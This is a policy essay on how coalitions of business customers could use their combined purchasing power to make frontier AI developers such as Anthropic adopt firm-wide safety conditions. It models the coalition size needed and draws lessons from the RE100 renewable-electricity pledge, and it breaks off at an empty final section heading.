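# Buyer coalitions and collective purchasing commitments for AI safety

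## What is a buyer coalition, and why would AI customers want one?

A buyer coalition is a group of independent organisations that keep their own budgets but commit to common terms, a common standard or a common purchase. They do this because a supplier that could ignore any one of them may have to respond to the whole group. Governments buy vaccines this way, and companies have used coalitions to push for more renewable electricity and for better conditions in garment factories.

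The same idea could apply to artificial intelligence. A few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, sell to many thousands of businesses. Any of those businesses can set a safety condition, meaning something the developer must do about risk before the business will buy or renew. But the developer may have no reason to agree.

Businesses have selfish reasons to care how carefully a developer works. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that companies already treat AI risk as business risk and that uncertainty about it holds back adoption. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described some of these risks in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 for its stock-market listing. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports the company's warnings that it remains unclear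 when an AI agent's actions legally bind the organisation that deploys it, that contractual limits on liability may not hold, and that a severe enough AI incident could exceed what the insurance industry can cover. A better indemnity clause does little for a customer if an incident is that severe, and preventing one depends largely on what the developer does before releasing the product.

### What one customer weighs

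Suppose a company spends $5 million a year with Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) announced on 28 May that its run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion earlier that month. Run-rate revenue projects current sales over a full year, typically by multiplying the latest month by twelve (Willison, 2026). On that figure, the company supplies about 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue. By the end of October the run rate had risen to about $81 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, so the same $5 million made up only about 0.006%.

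The $5 million customer in the example would rank well up the client list, but its departure would still be hard to find in the accounts. Franzen reports from the prospectus that, in the year to 30 September, more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million, and about 250 of them brought in at least $10 million. The run rate rose by $10 billion in October alone, and at that average pace growth makes up for a lost $5 million customer in a little over twenty minutes. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) gives another measure from the filing, a net revenue retention rate of about 900%. For every $100 that customers spent a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, even counting those who cut back or left.

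The departure would probably not leave expensive machines idle either. Anthropic told investors that it has at times wanted more computing capacity than cloud providers would supply. When capacity is that short, another customer can likely use what the first one gives up. This is an inference from the shortage, and it would be weaker in a slump. But even in the third quarter of 2026, when slowing growth worried investors, Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*.

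The developer might not learn why the customer left, because sales figures don't show whether a firm left over safety or price. Usage-based sales supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and a customer on such terms can cut back just by running fewer tasks.

Leaving also hurts the customer. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) cites a poll of 500 US executives by the automation company Zapier, which found that 47% of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI vendor shut off its service tomorrow. A software vendor's poll deserves some caution, and a planned move is easier than a sudden cut-off. Still, a customer's threat to leave is weak if leaving would hurt the customer badly and the supplier hardly at all.

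Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none exceeded 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The company warned investors that some large customers could reduce or stop their spending. A customer that large can presumably get a hearing on its own. Many others buy through Google, Amazon or Microsoft, which bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales brought in 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026). A business that buys Claude this way would have to take its safety condition to the reseller first.

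Suppliers fear losing many customers at once over price. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, chief executive of the company Mill, who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Nobody has to organise this switching, because each business keeps what it saves. But a business that leaves to change how a developer trains its models pays the full cost of moving and gets nothing in return, because it is too small to change anything alone. It has a reason to leave only if enough others leave too, which a coalition can arrange.

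### Six forms of coalition

Coalitions differ in how tightly they bind their members. The loosest form is a public pledge, in which each member announces a goal and then buys on its own. For example, companies in RE100, which the non-profit Climate Group started in 2014 with the disclosure organisation CDP, promise to run entirely on renewable electricity by a stated year. A tighter form is a common standard, in which members agree on what a supplier must show them, so the supplier faces one test instead of dozens. Large food retailers used the Global Food Safety Initiative, set up in 2000, to agree on which food-safety certificates they would accept.

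In a pooled purchase, members combine their orders. For example, governments in Latin America and the Caribbean buy vaccines through the Pan American Health Organization's Revolving Fund, which negotiates for all of them. An advance commitment is a promise to buy something that does not yet exist, or exists only at small scale. In 2022, the payments company Stripe, with Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey, launched a carbon removal fund called Frontier and promised $925 million for removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere.

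Under a monitored supplier code, the members write rules for how their suppliers operate and pay somebody to check. Clothing brands that join the Fair Labor Association accept its workplace code for the factories that make their goods, and the association sends assessors to a sample of those factories. In an organised refusal to buy, the members agree to stop purchasing from any supplier that fails a test. In 2006, for example, the big soybean traders in Brazil agreed not to buy soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon.

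AI customers could use any of these, or several in turn, for instance by agreeing on a common standard one year and refusing to renew contracts without it the next. Tomei and colleagues argue for standards, saying that purchasing rules shape what suppliers build, whether a government, a large company or a consortium sets them. Their examples are the US military, with an annual budget of $916 billion, and Walmart and Apple, whose purchasing rules extend to their suppliers' labour and environmental practices.

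These are all single, very large buyers, though. No customer that spends $5 million a year has Walmart's leverage, and a coalition tries to create that leverage by combining smaller customers. The comparison may also overstate how much leverage AI customers have. A manufacturer that loses Walmart may find no other customer like it, while a developer that is short of computing capacity may well have other buyers waiting.

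### Conditions on the product and conditions on the firm

What a customer asks for matters as much as how much it spends. A product-level condition, such as keeping a bank's data in Europe or giving a school stricter content filters, is one the supplier can meet for one customer and ignore for the rest. A firm-wide condition concerns how the supplier trains or releases all its models, so the supplier cannot meet it for one customer alone. Developers train a model at great expense and then serve it to every customer, so a clause in one customer's contract cannot fix a problem that arose in training.

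Extra filters for one school cost the developer roughly in proportion to the size of the account, and it can add them to the bill. A firm-wide concession costs the same no matter who asks for it or how many ask. For example, a delay that loses the developer one day's revenue at the May run rate would cost about $129 million. That is some 26 times what the $5 million customer pays in a year, so no sensible supplier would agree to it for one account. But each customer that joins the request adds to the revenue at stake without raising the cost of the delay, so a large enough coalition could make the delay worth accepting.

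The benefit spreads in the same way. When a developer trains a model more safely because some buyers asked, the buyers who did nothing also benefit, as do people who buy nothing. This is the best argument for a coalition, but it is also a reason why one might never form. Each business would rather enjoy the result while others bear the cost, which economists call free-riding.

In practice, the line between product-level and firm-wide conditions can move. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was ordered to block foreign nationals from its top models. According to Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, whom ITPro quotes, Anthropic could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. The restriction on some users therefore applied to all of them for a while. Buyers should probably worry more about a firm-wide condition becoming a product-level one.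 This could happen if a developer answered a demand for outside testing by letting evaluators test only the version it sells to the coalition's members.

### Four sample conditions

The following conditions are illustrations, and not any group's programme.

- (a) The developer publishes a safety framework, a document that states which dangers it tests for and what it will do about them, and reports on its own compliance.
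- (b) The developer tells its customers of serious incidents within 72 hours.
- (c) The developer has outside evaluators test its models before release.
- (d) The developer halts training or release when a model crosses a stated danger threshold and adequate safeguards are not in place.

Only (b) is plainly product-level, since a developer can promise one customer prompt warning of incidents without promising it to the others. The deadline would be familiar to most legal departments, because EU data-protection law gives companies 72 hours to report a personal-data breach to the regulator. A determined $5 million customer might win (b) on its own.

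The other conditions apply to the whole firm. Anyone can read a published framework, and one round of outside testing covers a model that all customers use. But the conditions differ greatly in how much they burden the developer. Condition (a) takes staff time and perhaps causes some embarrassment. Condition (c) can delay a launch, and (d) can keep a product off the market while rivals keep selling theirs.

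The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will accept embedded outside evaluators on its own, which is close to (c), but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Yet the Indian Express reports that Anthropic disclosed in the same filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. So a developer may already do something like (d) when it judges that it should. A buyers' condition would require it to give up part of that judgment, which is a much larger concession. If fear of rivals is the main objection, a coalition would do better to ask for (d) from every frontier developer its members buy from than from only one.

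A coalition of AI customers would face four obstacles. Buyers who stay out get the same protection as buyers who join, so each has a reason to wait for others to join. Customers outside the coalition may buy whatever its members refuse. Competition law restricts agreements among separate firms about whom they will deal with and on what terms. And customers would struggle to verify much of what a developer does in training and testing a model.

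## How large must a coalition be to move a supplier?

A developer that cares about profit will accept a safety condition if refusing would cost it more than complying. The cost of refusing depends on what the coalition's members spend, how much of that is profit, and how much of the lost business other customers replace. The developer complies if

s × m × R × (1 − r) > C

R is the developer's annual revenue and s is the coalition's share of it, so the members spend s × R a year. The margin, m, is the part of each lost dollar that would have been profit. The leakage rate, r, is the share of refused purchases that outsiders make instead. C is what the condition costs the developer each year.

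### A worked example

In this example, annual revenue R is $47 billion, Anthropic's run rate in May 2026. The other numbers are assumptions, including a profit margin m of 0.5 and a cost of giving in, C, of $500 million. If customers who provide 10% of revenue threaten to leave and nobody would replace them, the developer would lose $4.7 billion in sales and $2.35 billion in profit, so it should give in. But if other customers would buy 80% of what the members refuse, the lost profit is only $470 million. This is slightly less than C, so the developer does better by letting the members go.

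To move a supplier, a coalition must account for at least C / (m × R × (1 − r)) of the supplier's revenue, which is about 2.1% with no leakage and about 10.6% with 80% leakage. Its members must together spend $1 billion a year with no leakage and $5 billion with 80% leakage, and these amounts don't depend on R. At October's run rate of $81 billion, the shares fall to 1.2% and 6.2%, but a coalition of customers that each spend $5 million a year still needs 200 or 1,000 members.

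Here, the margin m is the share of lost revenue that the developer doesn't recover through lower costs, rather than the margin in its accounts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter. Losing customers would still have made it worse off, because it would have saved the cost of serving them but not the cost of training models. Compute and infrastructure took 48% of revenue in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). If all of that cost disappeared along with the sales, m would be 52%. Some of it pays for training and would not disappear, so m could be higher.

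The value of m could also be lower. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and it would presumably give up that short-term capacity first. The threshold without leakage is 3.5% if m is 0.3 and 1.3% if m is 0.8.

Outsiders know even less about C. *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in its draft prospectus. A coalition would have to guess how much its condition would cost the developer, and the developer would have a reason to exaggerate that cost.

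### Cheap and costly conditions

The table uses the same revenue and margin for condition (b), prompt notice of incidents, and condition (d), a halt when a model crosses a danger threshold. All the costs are assumptions.

| Condition | Yearly cost | Share needed, no leakage | Share needed, 80% leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b) Incident notice within 72 hours | $5 million | 0.02% | 0.11% |
| The worked example | $500 million | 2.1% | 10.6% |
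| (d) Halt that forfeits 5% of a year's revenue | $1.2 billion | 5% | 25% |
| (d) Halt that forfeits 20% of a year's revenue | $4.7 billion | 20% | 100% |

For (b), two customers that spend $5 million each would be about enough if nobody replaced them, and ten would be about enough with 80% leakage.

Condition (d) is different because its cost is mostly lost sales, which grow with the developer. If those sales would have earned the usual margin, then both m and R cancel out, and the coalition's share, after leakage, has to exceed the share of a year's revenue lost to the halt. If a halt loses 20% of revenue and outsiders replace 80% of the purchases members withhold, even a coalition of every current customer would only match the developer's loss from halting.

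A loss of that size is possible. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). People familiar with the matter blamed much of the slowdown on the weak debut of its latest model, GPT-6.2. The outlook may have been too optimistic, and the release was disappointing rather than delayed, but the case suggests that revenue can depend heavily on a single model. Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive.

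A halt may set a supplier back further as AI speeds up AI research. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* that Anthropic thinks it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, roughly a doubling of the pace. At twice the pace, a supplier that halts for a month falls about twice as far behind rivals that keep going. It loses much less ground if they halt too, but then the coalition needs enough purchasing power over each of them.

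The relevant cost also includes only what the condition requires beyond what the developer already plans to do. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". If he keeps that promise, (d) may cost Anthropic little. The coalition would then mostly be asking for what it would get anyway, although a contract would make the promise harder to drop.

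### What the formula leaves out

The developer may doubt that members will leave as they threaten to. If it puts even odds on their staying, the thresholds double to about 4.3% and 21%. Switching costs are one reason for doubt. More than half of Anthropic's customers with at least $100,000 of yearly revenue now use both its developer platform and one of its own applications, up from around 30% at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). A customer that relies on both has more to replace, which raises the threshold.

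Switching costs can also work against the developer, because a customer that has rebuilt its systems around a rival's model probably won't come back the next year. If the condition is a single delayed release and the departing members stay away for three years, the developer should weigh three years of lost profit against one year's cost of meeting the condition, which cuts the threshold to about a third.

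Revenue growth lowers the share that a coalition needs. Anthropic's run rate was only $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), and on that revenue the worked example would have required 11% without leakage. But growth also shrinks the share of a coalition that doesn't recruit. Over the year to September 2026, Anthropic's trailing revenue grew about thirteenfold while spending by existing customers grew about ninefold. If those measures are comparable, a group that began with 10% of revenue ended with about 7%. Fast growth can also make departing members easier to replace, which raises the share needed.

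Falling prices raise the threshold unless costs fall too. If the developer in the example cut its prices by 20% while costs and volumes stayed the same, its margin would drop to 0.375 and the threshold without leakage would rise from 2.1% to 3.5%. In October OpenAI introduced a model at half the price of two of its other models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

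Reputation probably lowers the threshold, especially for a developer that markets itself on safety, because a public refusal could put off other customers and potential recruits. The threshold is higher if the developer worries that one concession will invite more demands. A rival that already meets the condition lowers it, because members can more credibly threaten to switch. But the threshold rises if rivals reject the condition and use the developer's delay to win its customers.

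The formula also assumes that the supplier decides based on profit. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single share, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). With that much control, the founders could accept a condition that loses money or refuse a profitable one, so the actual threshold could be lower or higher than the formula gives.

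### Why a firm-wide concession reaches every customer

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies' tendency to follow European Union rules even where those rules have no legal force. In her account, the EU market is too large for most companies to abandon, and its regulators have the capacity and the will to enforce strict rules. The rules also apply to what she calls inelastic targets, chiefly consumer markets, which a company cannot move elsewhere to escape regulation. Finally, the company must find it cheaper or easier to follow one standard everywhere than to keep several, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility.

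Apple's response to two EU laws shows why non-divisibility matters. After the EU required a common charging port, Apple switched to USB-C on new iPhones worldwide, since a separate design for one region would have been expensive. When another law required Apple to allow rival app stores in 2024, it allowed them only in the EU, since software can easily work differently in different regions.

As with the charging port, a developer would probably give every customer the same model, because training a second, more carefully made one just for coalition members would mean paying for much of the work twice. Filters and access rules are more like the app stores, since a developer could more easily change them for coalition members alone.

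A coalition adds little for a product-level condition, because the developer can weigh lost profit against cost one account at a time. At a margin of 0.5, a $5 million customer brings in $2.5 million of profit. With no leakage, a condition is worth granting if meeting it for this customer alone costs less than that.

A coalition is weaker than the EU in that its members can only withhold their own money, and the developer can look for other buyers. The EU can shut a product out of a market of some 450 million people, and nobody outside that market can buy in their place.

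### Countervailing power

In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that powerful sellers tend to give rise to powerful buyers. Retail chains such as Sears and A&P bought so much that manufacturers had to give them better terms. Galbraith called this countervailing power, and a coalition of AI customers would be trying to create it deliberately. But he thought it fails when demand exceeds supply, because a seller with other buyers waiting doesn't need to please a large one. A developer short of computing capacity is in much the same position.

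George Stigler, another economist, objected in 1954 that Galbraith had not explained why powerful buyers would pass their gains on to the public. This is a serious problem for a safety coalition. In the worked example, the developer would gain if the members dropped the condition in exchange for any total discount below $500 million. That could be almost 10% off the $5 billion they spend between them. Each member would keep its whole discount, whereas it would share the benefits of safer training with everyone. A coalition would need to rule out such deals before negotiating.

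### Who could supply the share?

In 2025 two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Under the worked example's assumptions, a customer with that share today could pass the 10.6% threshold alone. Anthropic's revenue has since become less concentrated. The investor-research site Sacra reports that customers outside the top five supplied 79% of third-quarter revenue, so the five largest supplied 21%, or about 4% each on average. One customer of that average size would be enough with no leakage, and three would be enough with 80% leakage. Many of Anthropic's biggest customers could leave fairly quickly because, according to Reuters, they have no long-term contract.

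Without the five largest customers, a coalition needs many more members. According to Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, for a total of $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. If the five largest supplied a quarter of all revenue, the rest of these customers averaged about $1.5 million each. A coalition of average members would need about 700 of them to reach $1 billion and about 3,400 to reach $5 billion. A coalition of larger customers could be smaller, since 100 of the roughly 250 customers above $10 million would supply at least $1 billion. The other 26% of revenue comes from about 40 million small customers, who would be very hard to organise.

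OpenAI is still private and has published less about its customers. It has about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, according to PYMNTS, and few of them could negotiate terms. But business customers now supply most of its revenue, up from 30% in earlier periods (Ryan 2026, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*), so a coalition is more practical than it used to be. OpenAI may also be sensitive to lost sales while it prepares to go public.

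### The position of the cloud companies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft could influence a developer more easily than almost anyone else. Their marketplaces handled 48% of Anthropic's sales, which at the May run rate would be about $22.6 billion a year, more than four times the $5 billion in the example. But most of that money is spent by other businesses. Reuters reports that Anthropic sets the prices and contracts directly with marketplace customers, so a coalition member could put its condition to Anthropic even though a cloud company sends the bill. If a cloud company stopped selling Claude, many of its customers could presumably buy from Anthropic or another marketplace, and the cloud company would lose its fee, which Reuters estimates at about 16 cents per dollar of sales in 2025.

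The three cloud companies are also Anthropic's customers. Anthropic has not named its five largest customers, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the three is among them.

As investors, Amazon and Google could lose a great deal if a buyers' condition lowered Anthropic's value. Each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offering price, The Tech Portal reports, so a 1% fall would cost each of them at least $1 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent, and Microsoft also joined a $26 billion private sale of shares at the time of the listing. Those shares carry no vote, according to Nolan, so they give their owners a financial interest in Anthropic's profits but no formal say in its safety decisions.

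The cloud companies' leverage over Anthropic comes mainly from the computing they supply. Rijo reports that Anthropic has agreed to buy about $121 billion of computing from Google, and thezvi cites further commitments of $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, which could influence how much computing they allocate to it and how hard they sell its models.

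They also develop competing models, and a condition that delayed Claude could help them sell their own. Other buyers might reasonably suspect their motives if they led a coalition. It would be safer to ask them to show in their marketplaces which models, including their own, meet the coalition's condition.

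## What has RE100 achieved?

RE100, the pledge to run entirely on renewable electricity, has more than 400 members, according to Climate Group's *RE100 Members*. Each member chooses its own deadline, 2050 at the latest. Climate Group doesn't negotiate prices or sign contracts for members.

The pledge's technical criteria define what counts as renewable electricity. Every year, members report how much electricity they used, where they used it and how they bought it through a questionnaire from CDP. Climate Group checks the answers against the criteria and publishes a progress figure for each member. Members that want Climate Group to endorse their public claims must keep those claims consistent with data it has checked, according to its *How RE100 members are held to account* (2026).

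### Certificates, contracts and old power stations

Electricity from a wind farm mixes with everything else on the grid, so nobody can trace it to a particular office. Companies instead use energy attribute certificates to claim that they use wind power. A wind farm's owner receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour (MWh) it generates, and whoever buys and cancels that certificate may claim to have used that megawatt-hour. The owner can sell the electricity to one customer and the certificate to another. A certificate sold this way is called unbundled.

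A power purchase agreement, or PPA, is a contract to buy a particular plant's output, often for ten years or more. A developer can show the contract to a bank before building the plant, as evidence of future income. In a virtual PPA, the buyer never takes the electricity. For example, a company might guarantee a wind farm $40 per MWh. When the market price is $30, the company pays the wind farm the $10 difference, and when the price is $50, the wind farm pays the company $10. The company usually gets the certificates and keeps buying electricity from its normal supplier.

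Members can also choose a green contract from their supplier or put solar panels on their own roofs. All of these count towards the pledge, but they differ greatly in cost. Suppose a company uses 100,000 MWh a year at $80 per MWh, for a bill of $8 million. If unbundled certificates cost $2 per MWh, the company can claim to be 100% renewable for another $200,000, or 2.5% of its bill. These prices are assumptions, but US certificates have often sold for a few dollars or less.

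Certificates from an old hydroelectric dam can be especially cheap, because the dam would run whether or not anyone bought them. For reporting years that start in 2024 or later, Climate Group therefore generally counts only electricity from plants that began operating, or had a major refit, within the past 15 years. Members may cover up to 15% of their consumption from older plants, and some contracts that began before 2024 are exempt. The limit excludes most old dams, but a company can still buy certificates from a ten-year-old wind farm whose owner built it without expecting income from them.

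### What members claim and what RE100 recognises

In Climate Group's *2024 RE100 Annual disclosure report* (2025), 405 members reported using 545 terawatt-hours (545 million MWh) of electricity a year. That is more than Germany uses and about 2% of world generation. Members claimed that 53% of this electricity was renewable, but Climate Group recognised only 42% because they did not supply enough detail about the rest.

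Of the 78 members that claimed to use 100% renewable electricity, Climate Group recognised 32 as doing so. Many of the others fell just short, including Apple at 98% and Meta at 99.8%. But the 32 used only 4 of the 96 TWh that all 78 consumed, so hardly any of the large companies that claimed 100% could fully support the claim.

Alphabet and Microsoft both claimed 100% renewable electricity, but Climate Group recognised 0% for each because RE100 assesses claims market by market and neither company had broken down its electricity use by country. Eight members, including these two, gave no such breakdown. Together they used 57 TWh, about three-quarters of all the consumption that members reported without a country. Alphabet, Microsoft, the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev and Starbucks accounted for nearly all of the 57 TWh.

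Alphabet and Microsoft are among the world's largest buyers of renewable power, and both have set goals that are stricter than RE100's in some respects. Still, other members have to take their word for it. Microsoft had also scored 0% in the previous two editions, and the bank Capital One had supplied no data for three editions in a row. Climate Group still listed all three companies as members at the end of August 2026. Members that withhold data apparently face few consequences beyond a poor score in a long table.

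Climate Group has since decided to stop publishing members' own figures alongside the ones it recognises. This keeps unsupported claims out of the table but makes the gap between claimed and recognised figures harder to see. The table will still give reasons for rejecting a claim. The first table under the 15-year limit was due in early 2026, according to an earlier version of Climate Group's *How RE100 members are held to account*. In mid-June the newest disclosure report on its *Our publications* page was still the 2024 edition.

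### Do the purchases add renewable power?

A purchase has additionality if it causes something that would not have happened otherwise. Climate Group can confirm that a member holds enough certificates from suitable plants, but this doesn't show that anyone built a plant because of those certificates.

In a 2014 paper, Michael Gillenwater, Xi Lu and Miriam Fischlein modelled the finances of American wind projects and found that selling renewable energy certificates to voluntary buyers made a negligible difference to whether a project was worth building, because the certificates' price was too low and too uncertain. A bank deciding whether to lend against a wind farm for 15 years won't give much weight to a few dollars per MWh that may disappear next year.

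*Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (Bjørn et al., 2022) examined 115 companies with approved climate targets. The companies reported that emissions from the electricity they bought fell by 31% between 2015 and 2019. Without the reductions they claimed through certificates, the fall was about 10%. This calculation assumes that certificates have no effect on emissions, which probably understates their effect slightly. The companies were not chosen for being in RE100, but RE100 members use the same kinds of certificates.

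Unbundled certificates were the largest single source of RE100 members' renewable electricity in the 2024 report, at 39%. Contracts with suppliers provided 29%, and PPAs provided 27%, down from 35% two years earlier. Climate Group attributes the fall mainly to growth in Asia, where PPAs are scarce. But new members there can't be the whole explanation, because PPAs delivered little more than before to the 305 companies that took part in all three editions. These companies raised their claimed renewable share from 48% to 58%, mostly through unbundled certificates and supplier contracts. Their recognised share rose only from 41% to 44%. The comparison is rough, because at least 88 of them merged with, bought or sold other businesses over that period.

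The age limit may already be changing what members buy. Plants less than 15 years old supplied 63% of their renewable purchases, up from 53% a year earlier, and Climate Group thinks members were preparing for the new rule. But better reporting could explain some of the rise, because members gave a starting date for 73% of purchases, up from 52%. The average age of the plants actually rose, from 11 years to 13.

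The best evidence on the other side comes from the United States. The Corporate Energy Buyers Association (CEBA, 2026) reports that companies have announced deals for more than 143 gigawatts (GW) of clean capacity there since 2014, nearly as much as the capacity of all the power stations in Texas. Developers won't build everything that companies announce, but CEBA estimates that projects with corporate backing already generate at least 4% of US electricity. Many of these projects got a long contract before construction, so a corporate buyer could well have determined whether they went ahead. Others would have found a different buyer, especially as wind and solar became cheap.

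RE100 can take credit for only part of this. Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed 49% of the world's corporate clean-power deals in 2025 (Stone 2026, *Meta, Amazon, Google, and Microsoft accounted for half of corporate PPA deals*), and Amazon has never joined RE100. CEBA counted a record 27 GW of US announcements in 2025, but 40% fewer companies made them than the year before. A few very large buyers that wanted power for their own reasons probably did more to get projects built than several hundred smaller pledges.

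### Changing the rules in China and Korea

RE100's members may have achieved more by giving governments a reason to listen to Climate Group. China introduced green electricity certificates in 2017, but a project could sell both a certificate and a carbon credit for the same electricity, so two buyers could claim the same benefit. The certificates also had no expiry date. RE100 published an assessment of these problems in 2020 and kept discussing them with the institute that advised on the system. In 2024 the Chinese authorities made certificates expire after two years and stopped projects from selling both. RE100 and the institute announced in May 2025 that the certificates now met RE100's criteria.

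This account comes from Climate Group's *Unlocking corporate leadership on renewables* (2026), and Climate Group has an obvious interest in RE100 appearing successful. The account is still fairly convincing, because the government fixed the specific faults that RE100 had identified. The reform made members' claims more credible. It is harder to tell whether it led to any additional wind or solar farms, because China had already passed its 2030 renewable capacity target by June 2024.

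RE100's influence is more doubtful in Korea. President Lee Jae-myung mentioned RE100 in his inaugural speech in June 2025, and his government later prioritised a target of 100 GW of renewable capacity by 2030. It also removed a minimum size for PPAs with plants on a company's own site, as RE100 had recommended. A president who wanted more renewables might have done all this without RE100, though the campaign clearly gave him a name that voters and exporters recognised. The government used that name for K-RE100, a scheme in which 88 public bodies are to raise their renewable share from an average of 14% to 60% by 2030, the level RE100 recommends. Their annual performance reviews now include their progress, according to ZDNet Korea's *재생에너지 중심 에너지 대전환, 공공기관 선도…‘공공기관 K-RE100’ 출범*.

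Before these changes, RE100's members had struggled for years to buy renewable electricity in Korea. Of the 183 members that operated there, 70 had trouble buying it in 2024, up from 39 in 2022, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nearly 4 in 10 firms participating in RE100 initiative face difficulties* (2026). They blamed high costs and a lack of ways to buy. Korea's electricity market offered very little renewable power, and for a long time the promises of several hundred large companies to buy it didn't change that.

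### Matching by the year or by the hour

RE100 compares a member's purchases with its consumption over a whole year, so a company can claim solar power for electricity it used at midnight. For example, a factory that uses 10 MWh every hour uses 240 MWh a day. If it buys the output of a solar farm that produces 30 MWh an hour for eight hours every day, which is also 240 MWh, the factory is 100% renewable by annual matching.

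Measured hour by hour, solar covers only a third of the factory's electricity. During the eight sunny hours, the factory can use only 10 of the 30 MWh generated each hour, which adds up to 80 of the 240 MWh it needs each day. The other 160 MWh of solar power goes to other customers, and the factory takes 160 MWh from the grid when the sun is down, perhaps from a gas plant. To reach 100% in every hour, it would need batteries, wind, or a source that runs at night, such as geothermal or nuclear power.

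The midday surplus may still reduce emissions if it replaces coal or gas. But Qingyu Xu, Jesse Jenkins and colleagues found in a 2024 paper in *Joule* that annual matching has little long-run effect on emissions. They modelled two regions of the United States, assuming that investors would build the most profitable plants. Solar farms were already profitable in many places, so a farm with a corporate contract mostly replaced one that somebody else would have built. Hourly matching cut emissions considerably, because it made companies pay for storage and round-the-clock sources that the market would not otherwise have supported.

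Hourly matching costs more than annual matching. In a 2024 study of European countries, Iegor Riepin and Tom Brown found that a company could cover 90–95% of its hours at a modest extra cost, but the last few percent were expensive unless long-duration storage or new clean power stations became available. A rule requiring 100% could lead some companies to give up voluntary purchases altogether. This worry is reasonable, given that 40% fewer companies announced US deals than a year earlier.

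Companies have fought over this question at the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which writes the rules most large companies use to account for their emissions. Under its existing rules, a company can use certificates from any hour of the year to reduce the emissions it reports from purchased electricity. In October 2025 the Protocol opened a consultation on stricter rules that would require companies to match certificates to their consumption by the hour and to buy from plants that could plausibly deliver power to them. The draft included relief for smaller companies. Climate Group had expected the final standard no earlier than 2027 and thought it could have a "profound impact" on RE100's rules.

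Google supported hourly matching. Amazon, Meta and General Motors helped to found the Emissions First Partnership in 2022, which instead wanted companies to calculate how much carbon their purchases avoided, wherever the plants were. This approach has some merit, because a solar farm on a coal-heavy grid can displace more carbon than one in California, where midday solar power is already plentiful. However, Xu and colleagues found that it had little long-run effect in the regions they modelled, for the same reason as annual matching. The approach would also save buyers the cost of finding clean power at night. Meta and General Motors belonged to RE100 while they argued against mandatory hourly matching, so some of a coalition's largest members may oppose the rules that would make its pledge more effective.

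### Policing the members

An AI coalition could have the same trouble with its members. Suppose they promise to buy only from developers that let outside evaluators test their models before release. One member might accept a developer that gave a consultant an afternoon with a nearly finished model. Another might apply the promise only to its main contract while its staff use an untested model bundled with other software. Both could claim full compliance, and the developers would have little reason to change.

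Weak compliance also reduces a coalition's bargaining power. RE100 recognised about four-fifths of the renewable electricity that its members claimed. If an AI coalition claimed to represent 12% of a developer's revenue, but only four-fifths of that spending depended on the condition, its true share would be 9.6%. That is below the 10.6% needed in the worked example with 80% leakage, so the coalition would fail even though its published total looked sufficient. The developer would probably notice the shortfall, since it can see which members keep renewing.

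A coalition should therefore define what counts as meeting the commitment before it recruits anyone, and require members to report which models they use and under which contracts. Some companies will consider this information commercially sensitive, as Alphabet and Microsoft may consider their electricity use. An outside accountant could check the figures and publish only totals. A member that still refuses to report should lose its membership after a fixed period. This rule is hard to enforce because the members that refuse may be the ones the coalition most needs.

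RE100 took about ten years to introduce its age limit, and by then members had already signed contracts that it felt obliged to exempt. An AI coalition has less time to correct a loose rule, because developers can release several generations of models in two or three years.

### Where electricity is an easier case

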